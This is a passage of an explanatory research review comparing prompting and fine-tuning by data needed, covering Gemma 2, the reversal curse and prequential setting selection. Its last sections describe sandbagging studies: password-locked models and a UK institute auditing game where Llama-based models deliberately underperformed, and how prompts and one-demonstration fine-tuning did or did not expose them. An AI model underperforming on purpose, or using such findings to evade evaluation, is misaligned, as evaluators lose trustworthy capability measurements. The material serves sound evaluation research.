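These figures could easily be wrong by ten examples or more. If each average is uncertain by two points, independently of the others, the gap between two of them is uncertain by about 2.8 points. Shifting the gap at 30 examples by that much puts the smallest model's crossover anywhere from 53 to 66 examples, and the largest model's anywhere from below 30 to 54, so the crossover may not fall as model size increases. Three of the tasks have only 46 to 87 training examples, but allowing for that lowers the estimates by no more than two examples.

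Changing the training method matters at least as much. When Bornschein and colleagues repeated the tests on the 9-billion-parameter model with LoRA, it scored 59.1% with 30 examples, compared with 52.8% for full fine-tuning and 57.1% for prompting. On those figures, the crossover point is no more than 30 examples, rather than the 45 estimated by interpolation. They also changed the optimiser, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights, so LoRA may not account for all of the improvement. With 150 examples, the two kinds of fine-tuning scored about the same, at 70.2% and 69.7%.

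### Tasks that cross early, late or not at all

The Gemma experiments also include one task outside BIG-Bench Hard on which prompting hardly works. The model reads 20 binary digits and writes "Odd" or "Even" for each, depending on whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. With 300 demonstrations in the prompt, the 27-billion-parameter model got barely 2% of the sequences fully right. After fine-tuning on about 100 demonstrations, it got all of them right. Google's much stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro got only about 20% right when prompted with 100 demonstrations.

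By contrast, fine-tuning slightly lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's scores when it translated from Kurdish or Bemba into English. Bornschein and colleagues suggest that the model already had most of the relevant skill from pre-training, and that a few hundred sentence pairs were too few to add much, while training on them did a little damage.

They also tested 11 short classification tasks with 50 to 100 examples each. Prompting and fine-tuning scored within a point of each other on the two larger models, at about 82%, and fine-tuning scored 2.8 points higher on the smallest. These results are roughly consistent with crossover points of 40 to 60 examples.

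Prompting did especially badly when the correct answers contradicted those the model would normally give. In one test the experimenters reversed the answers to the walking-directions task, so that "No" meant the directions did lead back to the start. The prompted model did very poorly, and the fine-tuned one did much better. Adding a sentence explaining the reversal to the start of each fine-tuning example raised the fine-tuned scores considerably.

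Most of the other tests included no such explanation, so the model had to work out the task from the examples alone. The examples also gave only final answers, with no reasoning. Averaged over the course of fine-tuning, the largest model solved only 4% of two-step arithmetic problems, which are easy for a model that can write out its working. A better prompt might therefore have raised P(N), the best prompting score, and with it the crossover points.

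### Training on prompts that contain examples

The highest scores in the Gemma study came from a combination of the two methods. It works like this:

1. Choose one training example as the target.
2. Draw a few others at random and put them in front of it, as in a few-shot prompt.
3. Train the model to produce the target's answer, and also the answers of the examples in front of it.
4. Repeat with other targets and new draws.
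5. At test time, put training examples in front of the question in the same way.

Plain fine-tuning minimizes −log p(y | x), where x is an input and y is its answer. The combined method minimizes −log p(y | C, x), where C is the set of examples placed before the input, so training improves the model's use of those examples as well as its knowledge of the task.

| Gemma 2 size | Combined, 30 examples | Lead over the better single method | Combined, 150 examples | Lead over the better single method |
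|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.3 | 18.1 | 67.5 | 16.8 |
| 9 billion | 68.7 | 11.6 | 78.7 | 9.0 |
| 27 billion | 72.3 | 7.7 | 81.8 | 9.2 |

With 150 examples, the smallest model trained this way scored 67.5%, beating the largest model with a prompt, which scored 64.2%. The largest model trained this way scored 81.8%, beating a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro at 76.6%. Most of the benefit came from the first example placed in front of the target. In a test on eight of the tasks, placing more than about five examples there brought no further gain.

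The combined method uses the training examples twice, so it is neither purely prompting nor purely fine-tuning. If it counts as fine-tuning, the crossover would fall somewhere below 30 examples instead of at 41 to 60, because the combined method usually matched prompting when there were very few examples and was far ahead by 30.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) got a similar result on BIG-Bench Hard with only ten examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, using each example in turn as the target and the other nine as its demonstrations, in 40 random orders. Prompting averaged 50.5%, training on plain input–answer pairs 51.5% and the combined method 57.8%, each with a standard error of about 0.4. Training on a single fixed order lowered the combined method's score to 55.7%.

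Plain training therefore matched prompting at ten examples, far fewer than with Gemma 2. This may be because these tests included written instructions for each task, so the training examples didn't have to show what the task was.

The gains were uneven. On four tasks, including the bracket task, the combined method beat prompting by 20 to 50 points. On 13 of the 27 tasks (a count that splits some of the 23 tasks into versions), the difference was less than two points. Accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that training helps most when a task follows a regular pattern unfamiliar to the model, and least when the answer takes several steps of calculation, but they leave the question open.

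The same idea works without changing the weights. In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) start from the keys and values that a model computes when it reads the demonstrations, and train them directly. When training on one demonstration, they hide its own keys and values, because otherwise the model could copy the answer from them. They report accuracy well above ordinary prompting and close to that of the weight-training version, with more efficient training.

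### Qwen 3, and how the combination can fail

Bornschein and colleagues repeated part of their study on Qwen 3, an Alibaba model family, to check that the result was not specific to Gemma. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on five of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, in 2,400 runs. On the task they give as an example, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the combined method took the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 58% with 100 examples. A prompted 30-billion-parameter model stayed around 47% however many demonstrations it had.

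This is weak support because the task has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. The large model did no better than that, and the small one not much better. The smallest Gemma 2 averaged 79% on the same task over the course of combined training, so something about the Qwen models or their prompts probably lowered their scores. The result is more convincing as evidence that neither a larger model nor more demonstrations made prompting work well.

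The choice of examples placed before the target matters a good deal. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate from English into German, Hindi, Tamil and Lithuanian, with up to five examples in each training prompt. They found that the two usual ways of picking these examples each caused a different problem.

When the examples were random, the models gradually stopped using them. A random example rarely helps translate the target sentence, so training teaches a model to rely on its weights instead. When Malu and colleagues later put a closely related translation in the prompt, these models gained little from it and did worse than models trained on sentence pairs without examples.

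When the examples were the most similar ones available, the models kept using them but learned less of the task, and did worse on sentences with no close match. They also sometimes copied answers from the prompt. One model, asked to translate a sentence about side effects in clinical trials into Lithuanian, instead returned the translation from an unrelated example about the lactose in a tablet.

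Training on a mixture of prompts largely fixed both problems. Half of the prompts had random examples, a quarter had examples similar to the target, and a quarter had random examples plus one drawn with a preference for similar ones. In a tenth of the first two kinds, the experimenters also replaced an example with a reworded copy of the target and its correct answer. A model trained on this mixture has to distinguish relevant examples from irrelevant ones.

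The Gemma study used random examples, which had made the translation models ignore their prompts. But those models trained on 50,000 sentence pairs, and 150 examples may be too few to have the same effect. In one small test by Malu and colleagues, on an invented task with sequences of symbols and 200 training examples, random examples left the model worse than before training. They did not test classification or tasks that need much reasoning, so it is unclear how far this result applies to BIG-Bench Hard. An evaluator who trains a model this way should at least check that it still responds to a relevant example in its prompt.

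### The examples used to choose settings

If an experimenter uses held-out examples to choose settings, those examples count towards the data that fine-tuning needs. Ethan Perez and colleagues tested how well an experimenter can choose settings without held-out examples in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*.

Their prompting test asked models to complete facts, such as a person's place of birth. Each of the 41 kinds of fact had about a dozen possible wordings, and the experimenters used five examples to choose one. They used cross-validation, hiding each example in turn and measuring how well the model predicted its answer with the other four in the prompt. This closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best one. For models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the chosen wording beat the average one just 56% of the time. Using 40 examples instead of five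 brought no clear improvement.

The fine-tuning method was ADAPET, a descendant of PET that trains on 32 examples per SuperGLUE task. The 16 candidate configurations differed in when training stopped and how much of the text was hidden when the model practiced filling in missing words.

| Choice of settings | Average SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|
| Worst combination | 69.4 |
| Average combination | 73.9 |
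| Chosen by cross-validation on the 32 examples | 73.0 |
| Best combination, chosen with held-out examples | 77.2 |

Cross-validation did no better than picking a combination of settings at random. It also changed the ranking of methods. ADAPET's published score of 77.3 was three points above PET's, but when settings were chosen using only the 32 examples, ADAPET scored one point below PET. In a preliminary test with more data, Perez and colleagues found that cross-validation needed over 2,000 examples to choose better-than-average settings on two of the tasks, and that 9,000 were not enough on BoolQ.

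Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that PET avoids this problem, since it trains a model on each of several wordings and combines the models instead of searching for the best wording. With 10 or 100 training examples, the combination beat the best single wording on all three of their tasks. Four sensible wordings were enough, and adding many nonsensical ones did little harm. The usual learning rates also worked well on all three tasks. To catch failed runs, they looked for models that scored under 50% on their own training examples or gave the same answer to every input. Neither check requires holding out labeled examples.

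RAFT provides 50 labelled examples per task. On this benchmark, PET beat GPT-3 with nearly the same defaults, and Liu and colleagues did better still using T-Few with fixed settings. A fixed recipe can therefore work with very little data if someone has already found settings that suit similar tasks.

### Prequential evaluation

Bornschein and colleagues wanted to choose settings for each task without spending examples on it. They used prequential evaluation, a statistical method from the 1980s in which every example serves first as a test question and then as training data. For each combination of settings, the procedure is:

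1. Put the examples in a fixed order and start from the original model.
2. Ask the model for the answer to the next example, and record its score.
3. Train the model on that example for the chosen number of steps.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the examples run out.
5. Add up the recorded scores.

The experimenter keeps the settings with the best total. By then the model has trained on every example, so it is ready to use.

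This small illustration uses the rotated words and invented numbers. Suppose there are five examples and the choice is between 5 and 15 training steps on each. The table shows the probability the model assigns to the correct answer for each word just before training on it.

| Word | Examples already trained on | Probability with 5 steps | Probability with 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| asinoc = casino | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
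| yfrogg = froggy | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| plesim = simple | 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| iggestb = biggest | 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| astedro = roasted | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first row is the same in both columns because no training has happened yet. The average loss (negative log-probability) is 1.75 with 5 steps and 2.35 with 15, so the experimenter would choose 5. After 15 steps the model might well give a probability near one to every word it had trained on, so choosing by training loss would have led to the wrong number of steps. The model was memorising the answers, which can be detected only from its loss on the next word.

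Multiplying the probabilities in a column gives the probability of getting all five answers right in sequence, which is 0.00016 for one column and 0.000008 for the other. A setting scores well if it learns quickly and then predicts accurately. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length starts from the same running total of losses.

For Gemma 2, the search covered three learning rates and five epoch counts from 1 to 15, for a total of 15 combinations per task. The search also takes little computing time if held-out tests are not run along the way. Bornschein and colleagues ran those tests only to report their results, and they took up half to two thirds of the total computing time.

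Searching for the best combination for each task raised the fine-tuned scores by about two to three points with 30 examples and by four to ten with 150, compared with using a single combination for all 23 tasks. The single combination had an unfair advantage in this comparison, because it was chosen by its scores on the test examples. The combined method gained much less from the search, with almost no difference at 30 examples and one to three points at 150.

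Part of the gain for plain fine-tuning comes from a weakness of training on examples one at a time. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% with the prequential search and 60.2% with one fixed combination of settings. But with ordinary training, which mixes the order of the examples, a fixed combination reached 68.1%. The search is therefore mainly useful to someone who doesn't already know good settings, since using known ones loses little.

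Perez and colleagues had tested nearly the same criterion, which they called minimum description length, and it barely beat choosing a prompt at random. For ADAPET it was slightly worse than random, at 73.4. It seems to have worked on Gemma 2, perhaps because most of those results come from 30 to 150 examples rather than five or 32, and because some of the 15 combinations, such as a single pass through 30 examples, were probably bad enough to reject easily. But the Gemma study has no comparison with random choice, so we can't tell from it how reliable the method is. I wouldn't trust it to rank similarly good options on five examples.

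The search uses no extra data, so the counts of 41 to 60 include all the data fine-tuning needed for each task. The comparison slightly favors prompting, because its scores use the best number of demonstrations without counting any data needed to choose that number. The counts are also for averages over many tasks and runs, so fine-tuning would need more examples to reliably beat prompting on any one task.

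A prequential score can't replace a final test score, because it includes the mistakes the model made before it had learned much. With 150 examples, the largest fine-tuned model averaged 68.4% on the prequential measure and 72.6% on the reserved test questions. The smallest averaged 35.2% and 50.7%, so its prequential score understates what the trained model can do by more than 15 points. Some tasks therefore still have to be kept out of training for the final measurement.

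## What a model learns from the same data in a prompt and in training

Increasing the number of examples from 30 to 150 helped Gemma 2 a great deal when it was fine-tuned on them, but hardly at all when they were in its prompt. One reason is that a few demonstrations can show a model which of its existing abilities to use, after which more demonstrations add little. Fine-tuning can build an ability the model lacks, but it needs more data and can go wrong in ways that prompting does not.

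### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two uses of demonstrations. In task recognition, the model works out which familiar task the demonstrations belong to and does it as it learned to in pre-training. In task learning, it picks up a new rule that links inputs to answers. A model that only recognises tasks makes the same prediction whichever label stands next to whichever input:

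p(y | x, the pairs (x₁, y₁) … (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, the inputs x₁ … x_K, the labels y₁ … y_K)

Wrong labels in the prompt should therefore do little harm to recognition. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) had already tested this on six models, from GPT-2 Large to GPT-3, and up to 26 datasets. With 16 demonstrations, replacing correct labels with random ones usually lowered scores by zero to five points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Scores hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were correct or random.

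Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered most scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input. The models apparently used the demonstrations to identify the kind of input text and the possible answers.

Pan and colleagues found that this holds less well for large models. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets with three kinds of label, illustrated here with two film reviews:

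| Labels | "A delightful film" | "A dull mess" | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | recognition and learning |
| Random | negative | negative | recognition |
| Abstract | 1 | 0 | learning |

Prompts with abstract labels contained no instructions, and the experimenters changed which number stood for which class from prompt to prompt.

With random labels, accuracy stayed flat as models grew and as prompts got longer. Given eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about ten points above guessing. With abstract labels, small models gained nothing from extra demonstrations, but large ones improved steadily. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The improvement was smaller for judging whether one sentence follows from another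 than for judging sentiment.

Abstract labels are a weak test of learning, because a model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only has to infer which kind is labeled 1. Pan and colleagues accept that this might be an advanced form of recognition. Their results show that a large model can learn new labels for a distinction it already knows, which is much less than learning a new skill.

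There is some evidence that task recognition and task learning are separate inside the network. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced them to different attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Some heads move the model's internal state towards the task's possible labels, and others turn it towards the correct one. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

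### Counting the gain in bits

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) derives a formula for how many bits, on average, examples save a model in predicting a new answer, whether the examples are in the prompt or used for fine-tuning. Each doubling of the correct answer's probability saves one bit.

average gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

*Bits stored* is the information about the answer held in the prompt or the trained weights. *Prior repair* is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations about answers, regardless of the specific question. *Decoding loss* is the loss from using the stored information poorly.

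Suppose the labels "positive" and "negative" are equally common, and a model without demonstrations gives each a probability of 0.05. Demonstrations with random labels can lead it to predict only these two words, which raises each probability to 0.5 and reduces the loss by log₂(0.5/0.05), or 3.3 bits. Predicting the right label with certainty would reduce the loss by only one more bit. The 3.3-bit reduction can't fully explain the earlier results, because Min and colleagues compared only the valid labels with one another. Their gains in accuracy must have come from something else, such as correcting a preference for one of the labels.

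The formula also limits how much fine-tuning can outperform a prompt with the same examples. If all the examples fit in the context window and the model's stored keys and values preserve them, the prompt loses no information. Fine-tuning's lead then can't exceed the prompt's decoding loss, which comes from the model using the prompt badly.

Chlon and Huang tested the theory on a transformer with 104,194 parameters that they had trained to do linear regression from examples in its prompt. When all the examples fit in the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the predictions worse. When the window held only the last eight examples, fine-tuning overtook prompting at 128 examples. With a window of 16, the crossover came at 256. The network was already good at learning this kind of task from a prompt, so fine-tuning helped only by using examples that did not fit in the prompt.

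GPT-2 used its prompt less well. Fine-tuning it on four passages of Shakespeare beat putting the same passages in the prompt by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token.

### Where training on a small sample goes wrong

Many different settings of the weights can fit a few examples, and chance partly decides which one training reaches. Li and colleagues' LoRA runs on film reviews differed by up to 29 points when only the random seed changed. The order of the data matters too. When Bornschein and colleagues trained Gemma 2 on the examples one after another instead of in mixed order, it scored about eight points lower.

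Failed training runs increase the amount of data fine-tuning needs to beat prompting on average. If four runs in five score 90% and the fifth scores 50%, fine-tuning averages 82%, which is worse than a prompt that always scores 85%. Prompts are also sensitive to the order and wording of their demonstrations, but trying another prompt takes far less compute than another training run.

A model can also learn from training to rely on a surface feature that happens to predict the answer. On HANS, the test that Mosbach and colleagues used to detect models that only match words, the 125-million-parameter OPT scored 14 points lower than the 13-billion-parameter one after the same training. Training the smallest models on up to 128 examples raised their accuracy on ordinary test questions, but their HANS scores stayed low. More data of the same kind doesn't help if the surface feature predicts the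 right answer in nearly all of it.

Memorisation is the third problem. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts about invented celebrities. They then gave it a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names. Guessing would have scored 25%, but the model scored close to zero. The correct names had only come before their descriptions in the training data, and the model preferred names that had come after any description.

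### The reversal curse

The celebrity test comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each invented fact, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description did. The questions then asked for the second item given the first, or the reverse. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model gave exactly the right answer:

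| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question was reversed, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues tried other settings and models, a dataset more than ten times as large, and adding facts stated in both orders to hint that facts can be reversed, but none of this helped. Yet models can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

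The next-token loss may explain the difference. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A but does not reward predicting A from B. In a prompt, both names are in the context, so attention can find A when the question mentions B.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation with Gemma 3 4B. Ordinary fine-tuning again left reversals near 0%. They then preceded each full sentence with a copy that had some words hidden, so the model sometimes had to predict A after seeing B. Accuracy on the celebrity facts rose to 45.0%. When they never hid A, it fell back to 0%. The model's internal states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, so it had probably stored two separate facts rather than one that works in both directions.

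### Invented facts, reversals and syllogisms

Lampinen and colleagues extended the comparison to other kinds of inference. They either put the training data in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt or trained the model on it for 200 to 1,000 steps. All the facts were invented, and most used nonsense words, so the model could not have learned the answers in pre-training.

| Training data | What the test requires | Result |
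|---|---|---|
| 3,600 sentences about celebrities | name a celebrity from a description | prompting nearly perfect, fine-tuning near zero |
| 100 comparisons, each with ten different openings | from "femp are more dangerous than glon", infer that glon are less dangerous | prompting ahead, by a smaller margin |
| 69 syllogisms | from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", infer that all troff are yomp | prompting far ahead, fine-tuning above chance |
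| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories | reversals, syllogisms and facts about barely mentioned categories | prompting moderately ahead, with little gain on the barely mentioned categories |

For the largest datasets, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, because the model handled longer prompts poorly. Many facts appeared in several documents, so the share of information left out was smaller than the share of documents.

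Fine-tuning did best where loose association gives the right answer. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may well connect X with Z without logical inference. The articles also contained associations that could help with reversals. For example, learning that eagles have wings could help a model classify them as birds, even if its training text said only that birds include eagles.

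Prompting's advantage also depended on the model and the words used. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on the articles' syllogisms when prompted than when fine-tuned. The larger model's prompted score dropped sharply when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

They also tested a skill in a preliminary experiment that was closer to the tasks evaluators care about. The skill was computing "derivatoids", an invented operation that resembles taking a derivative. It turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and "sin" into "meep", and another rule covers products. Prompting scored higher with few examples, but its score stayed about the same as examples were added, while fine-tuning kept improving. Both methods did nearly as well on new combinations of known parts as on combinations they had seen.

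### Adding the model's own inferences

Lampinen and colleagues' remedy for fine-tuning on facts uses the prompt to write more training data. It has two parts:

1. Give the model one sentence at a time and ask for rephrasings and reversals.
2. Put the whole dataset in the prompt and ask what follows from each document when combined with the others.

They then fine-tuned on the original data and the new sentences together. This raised the score on the celebrity reversals to about the prompted score, and it beat prompting in many of the other tests. The new sentences state only what the original data imply, so that training can reward the model for predicting it.

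The method can raise the fine-tuned score, F(N), without raising N, the number of human-written examples. An experimenter who fine-tunes only on the raw data may conclude that the model needs more examples when it needs the same facts stated in more ways.

Fine-tuning a model on generated inferences doesn't teach it to draw similar inferences from other facts. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of facts and added generated inferences only for the first. On the second set, the model did no better than after plain fine-tuning. Teaching it to recall and combine its stored facts in a written chain of reasoning helped on both sets. On syllogisms from the first set, it came close to a model with all the facts in its prompt. It remained well behind on questions that could be answered only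 by reversing a stored fact. For those, it had to propose candidates and check each one against what it remembered, and the checks were unreliable.

### A language that no model has seen

Ghosh and colleagues use invented languages to test a new skill with no facts to look up. The main language's grammar has several layers of symbols, and most symbols can expand in two equally likely ways. At the bottom layer, one symbol becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3". The string in their worked example requires 23 such choices, so its probability is about one in 8.4 million. Memorising such unlikely strings is useless, so the model has to learn how they are built.

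The models received between 1 and 1,024 strings and no instructions. Fine-tuning overtook prompting in most of the models. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving as their prompts grew longer, even before their context windows were full, and their predictions got worse near the limit.

Changing the symbols without changing the grammar affected prompting much more than fine-tuning. Qwen-2.5-7B's prompted score was lowest with tokens that had rarely appeared in pre-training. Prompting depends on what the model already associates with the tokens in the prompt, which also fits the drop in Gemini's performance caused by nonsense names.

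For the out-of-distribution test, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five of the grammar's rules and gave the models no examples of the new version. Prompting and fine-tuning performed almost equally well. Both did adequately with one changed rule and poorly with more.

The equal scores are not evidence against Lampinen and colleagues' finding that prompting generalised better on reversals and syllogisms. Their test questions followed logically from the training data, whereas the original strings don't imply the changed rules, so a prompted model could not have inferred them.

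The derivatoids are the closer comparison, and there both studies found that fine-tuning makes better use of additional examples of a new procedure. They differ on small samples, where prompting led for Gemini but not for most of the models Ghosh and colleagues tested. Those models had at most 13 billion parameters and no instruction training, so they may have been worse at using a prompt.

### From explanations to crossover points

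If a task is familiar to the model, the prompt only has to identify it, so the prompted score should level off after a few demonstrations. Fine-tuning can then take very many examples to overtake prompting, as it did for small models on film reviews, or never overtake it, as with Gemma 2 on translation. It can also overtake prompting early, because training can bring out an existing ability with very few examples. When both methods score near the maximum, small differences in the setup can greatly change the number of examples fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting.

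When a skill is unfamiliar to the model, the prompted score starts low and stays low, so fine-tuning does better as soon as it has enough data to teach the rule. Gemma 2 almost always failed the odd-or-even task when prompted, and fine-tuning must have overtaken prompting by about 100 examples, even though the task was hard for the model.

Prompting should stay ahead of fine-tuning longest when the examples contain the answer. A long prompt lets the model find the most similar example, which probably explains why prompting led for so long on Clinic-150. If the answer follows from the data but never appears as a training target, fine-tuning may never overtake prompting. Berglund and colleagues found that a larger dataset did not make models better at reversing facts they were trained on.

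A quick way to find out which case applies is to replace the labels in the demonstrations with random ones. If the prompted score barely drops, the demonstrations are probably just identifying the task, and adding more is unlikely to help. A large drop means the model is learning from the pairs. For tasks with free-text answers, an evaluator could pair each input with the answer to a different one. None of these studies checked whether the size of the drop predicts the crossover point, so the test can help decide what to try next but can't replace a fine-tuning run.

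## Recovering deliberately hidden abilities from a few demonstrations

Evaluators worry most about a model that can do a task but doesn't show it. Ordinary experiments can't measure how much data it takes to bring out such an ability, because nobody knows how well the model could have scored. Password-locked models avoid this problem. They do well only when the prompt contains a password, so their score with the password is a known ceiling. An experimenter can train such a model without the password and measure how much of the missing performance returns.

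### Four tasks with a known ceiling

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues ran the main experiments of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. By their definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the ability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, the prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary.

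They locked open models with 7 billion parameters on four tasks:

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH: mathematics with written working | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the mistake in a program | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder | GPT-4's reference explanations |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions | 15,439 | Mistral | the correct letters |

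Without the password, the locked models performed about the same as much weaker models. The experimenters took demonstrations from 30% of each dataset and test questions from another 20%, and kept both separate from the problems used for locking.

Every MMLU prompt included one question with its correct answer, and the locked model still answered badly. However, Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to build locks that withstand clever prompts, and they consider their models a poor fit for testing prompting methods. Their results compare F(N), the fine-tuned score, with the ceiling and don't include a serious estimate of P(N), the best prompting score.

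### One written answer or a few hundred letters

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and using 512 demonstrations worked little better than using four. On code and mathematics, the trained models came close to the ceiling. Recovering performance on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, took a few hundred demonstrations.

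Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole written answer is more informative than a letter and harder to memorise. A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of the first effect. Suppose the locked model has a strong way of answering and a weak one, and training has to move it from the weak to the strong. An answer y to a question x favours the strong way by

log₂ [p_strong(y | x) / p_weak(y | x)] bits.

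If the strong way gives the correct letter a probability of 0.6 and the weak way gives it 0.25, one letter provides log₂(0.6/0.25), or about 1.3, bits of evidence for the strong way. If the strong way gives each token of a 200-token program a probability of 0.9 and the weak way gives each 0.8, the program provides 200 × log₂(0.9/0.8), or about 34, bits, as much as about 27 letters.

When the demonstrations are multiple-choice answers, memorisation may be a bigger obstacle than the small amount of information in each letter. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large share of a model's best performance when the ability already exists, so a handful of letters should carry enough information. But a model can fit a single answer of C by answering C to every question, and it can fit a few dozen answers by memorising them. Neither change brings out what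 it knows about biology or law. Demonstrations that are programs leave fewer such shortcuts.

The experimenters trained on each demonstration many times. With one demonstration they tried 256, 512 and 1,024 passes, and with four they tried 64, 128 and 256. They kept whichever number gave the best average score on the test questions. The one-demonstration results therefore also relied on those questions, roughly 770 for the coding task. Choosing among three options probably didn't inflate the scores much, but an evaluator with a single demonstration and no other way to score answers would have to guess the number of passes.

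### The UK institute's test on a larger model

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for a model ten times as large. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of testers five models without saying which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Two of them were, Cedar and Oak, both versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on Intercode CTF, a set of 78 hacking challenges in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text.

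Prompting was unreliable. The testers tried few-shot prompts and 16 other instructions, including Bible verses, which they didn't expect to help an ordinary model. Two of the ordinary models improved more than Cedar did. Prompts unrelated to the task sometimes raised ordinary models' scores as much as sensible prompts did, and different models responded to different prompts. The testers noticed that Oak gained 8 points on the hacking challenges, but similar gains in ordinary models had already misled them.

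They then trained the models on one demonstration per task, a transcript of a Claude Opus model solving a problem that the tested model found difficult. They again trained for many passes and kept the checkpoint with the best score on the evaluation. Cedar ended above its password score every time. The tasks it had underperformed on included GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These questions are multiple-choice like MMLU's, but the model writes out its reasoning before it gives a letter, so one demonstration contains far more than a letter. This fits the explanation based on answer length.

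The content of the demonstration mattered too. When the testers instead trained the models to stop refusing requests, no model's score on the evaluations improved, and most scores fell.

The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges during the exercise. Afterward, when they knew which models had hidden abilities, they trained it on one transcript, and its score rose by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13. A score on 78 challenges has a standard error of at most about 6 points, so the 22-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, although picking the best point in training inflates the gain somewhat. The transcript may have taught Oak how to approach such challenges as well as bringing out what it already knew, and the password may have failed to bring out everything. In either case, the 35-point gain is a poor estimate of how much Oak had been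 hiding.

Ordinary models also gained. One rose by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and Llama 3.1 8B rose by 10 on part of BIG-Bench Hard. A jump after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was underperforming on purpose, but the training still corrects a score that was too low.

The largest gains in ordinary models came from a flaw in the tic-tac-toe task. After training on a single game, most models scored close to 100%. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could repeat the demonstrated moves. An evaluator has to check that a demonstration doesn't give away the solutions to the test questions.

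Taylor and colleagues had only two models with hidden abilities, both made from the same original. Together with the four earlier tasks, their results are good evidence that one long demonstration can be enough, but they don't show how likely it is to be enough for another model.

### When five examples in the prompt did better

A comparison from November 2026 is less favourable to fine-tuning. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, used multiple-choice questions, and the demonstrations gave the correct answers. In one set of tests, an instruction in the prompt told the model to underperform. The table shows accuracy on MMLU in per cent, with the standard deviation over five training runs:

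| Model | No intervention | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA, four examples | Full fine-tuning, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 64.9 ± 5.2 | 68.1 ± 9.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 57.1 ± 10.9 | 63.6 ± 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 60.1 ± 6.4 | 62.4 ± 7.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 74.5 ± 11.6 | not tested |

Fine-tuning won on three of the four models. On Qwen3, the prompt beat full fine-tuning on eight training examples, which averaged 66.0%, but fell just behind fine-tuning on 16, which averaged 73.8%. The same happened on the two other sets of questions. The crossover for this model therefore lay between 9 and 16 examples, measured against one fixed prompt with five examples. On MMLU, the lead was less than one point with a standard deviation of two, so it doesn't meet the standard for a reliable crossover.

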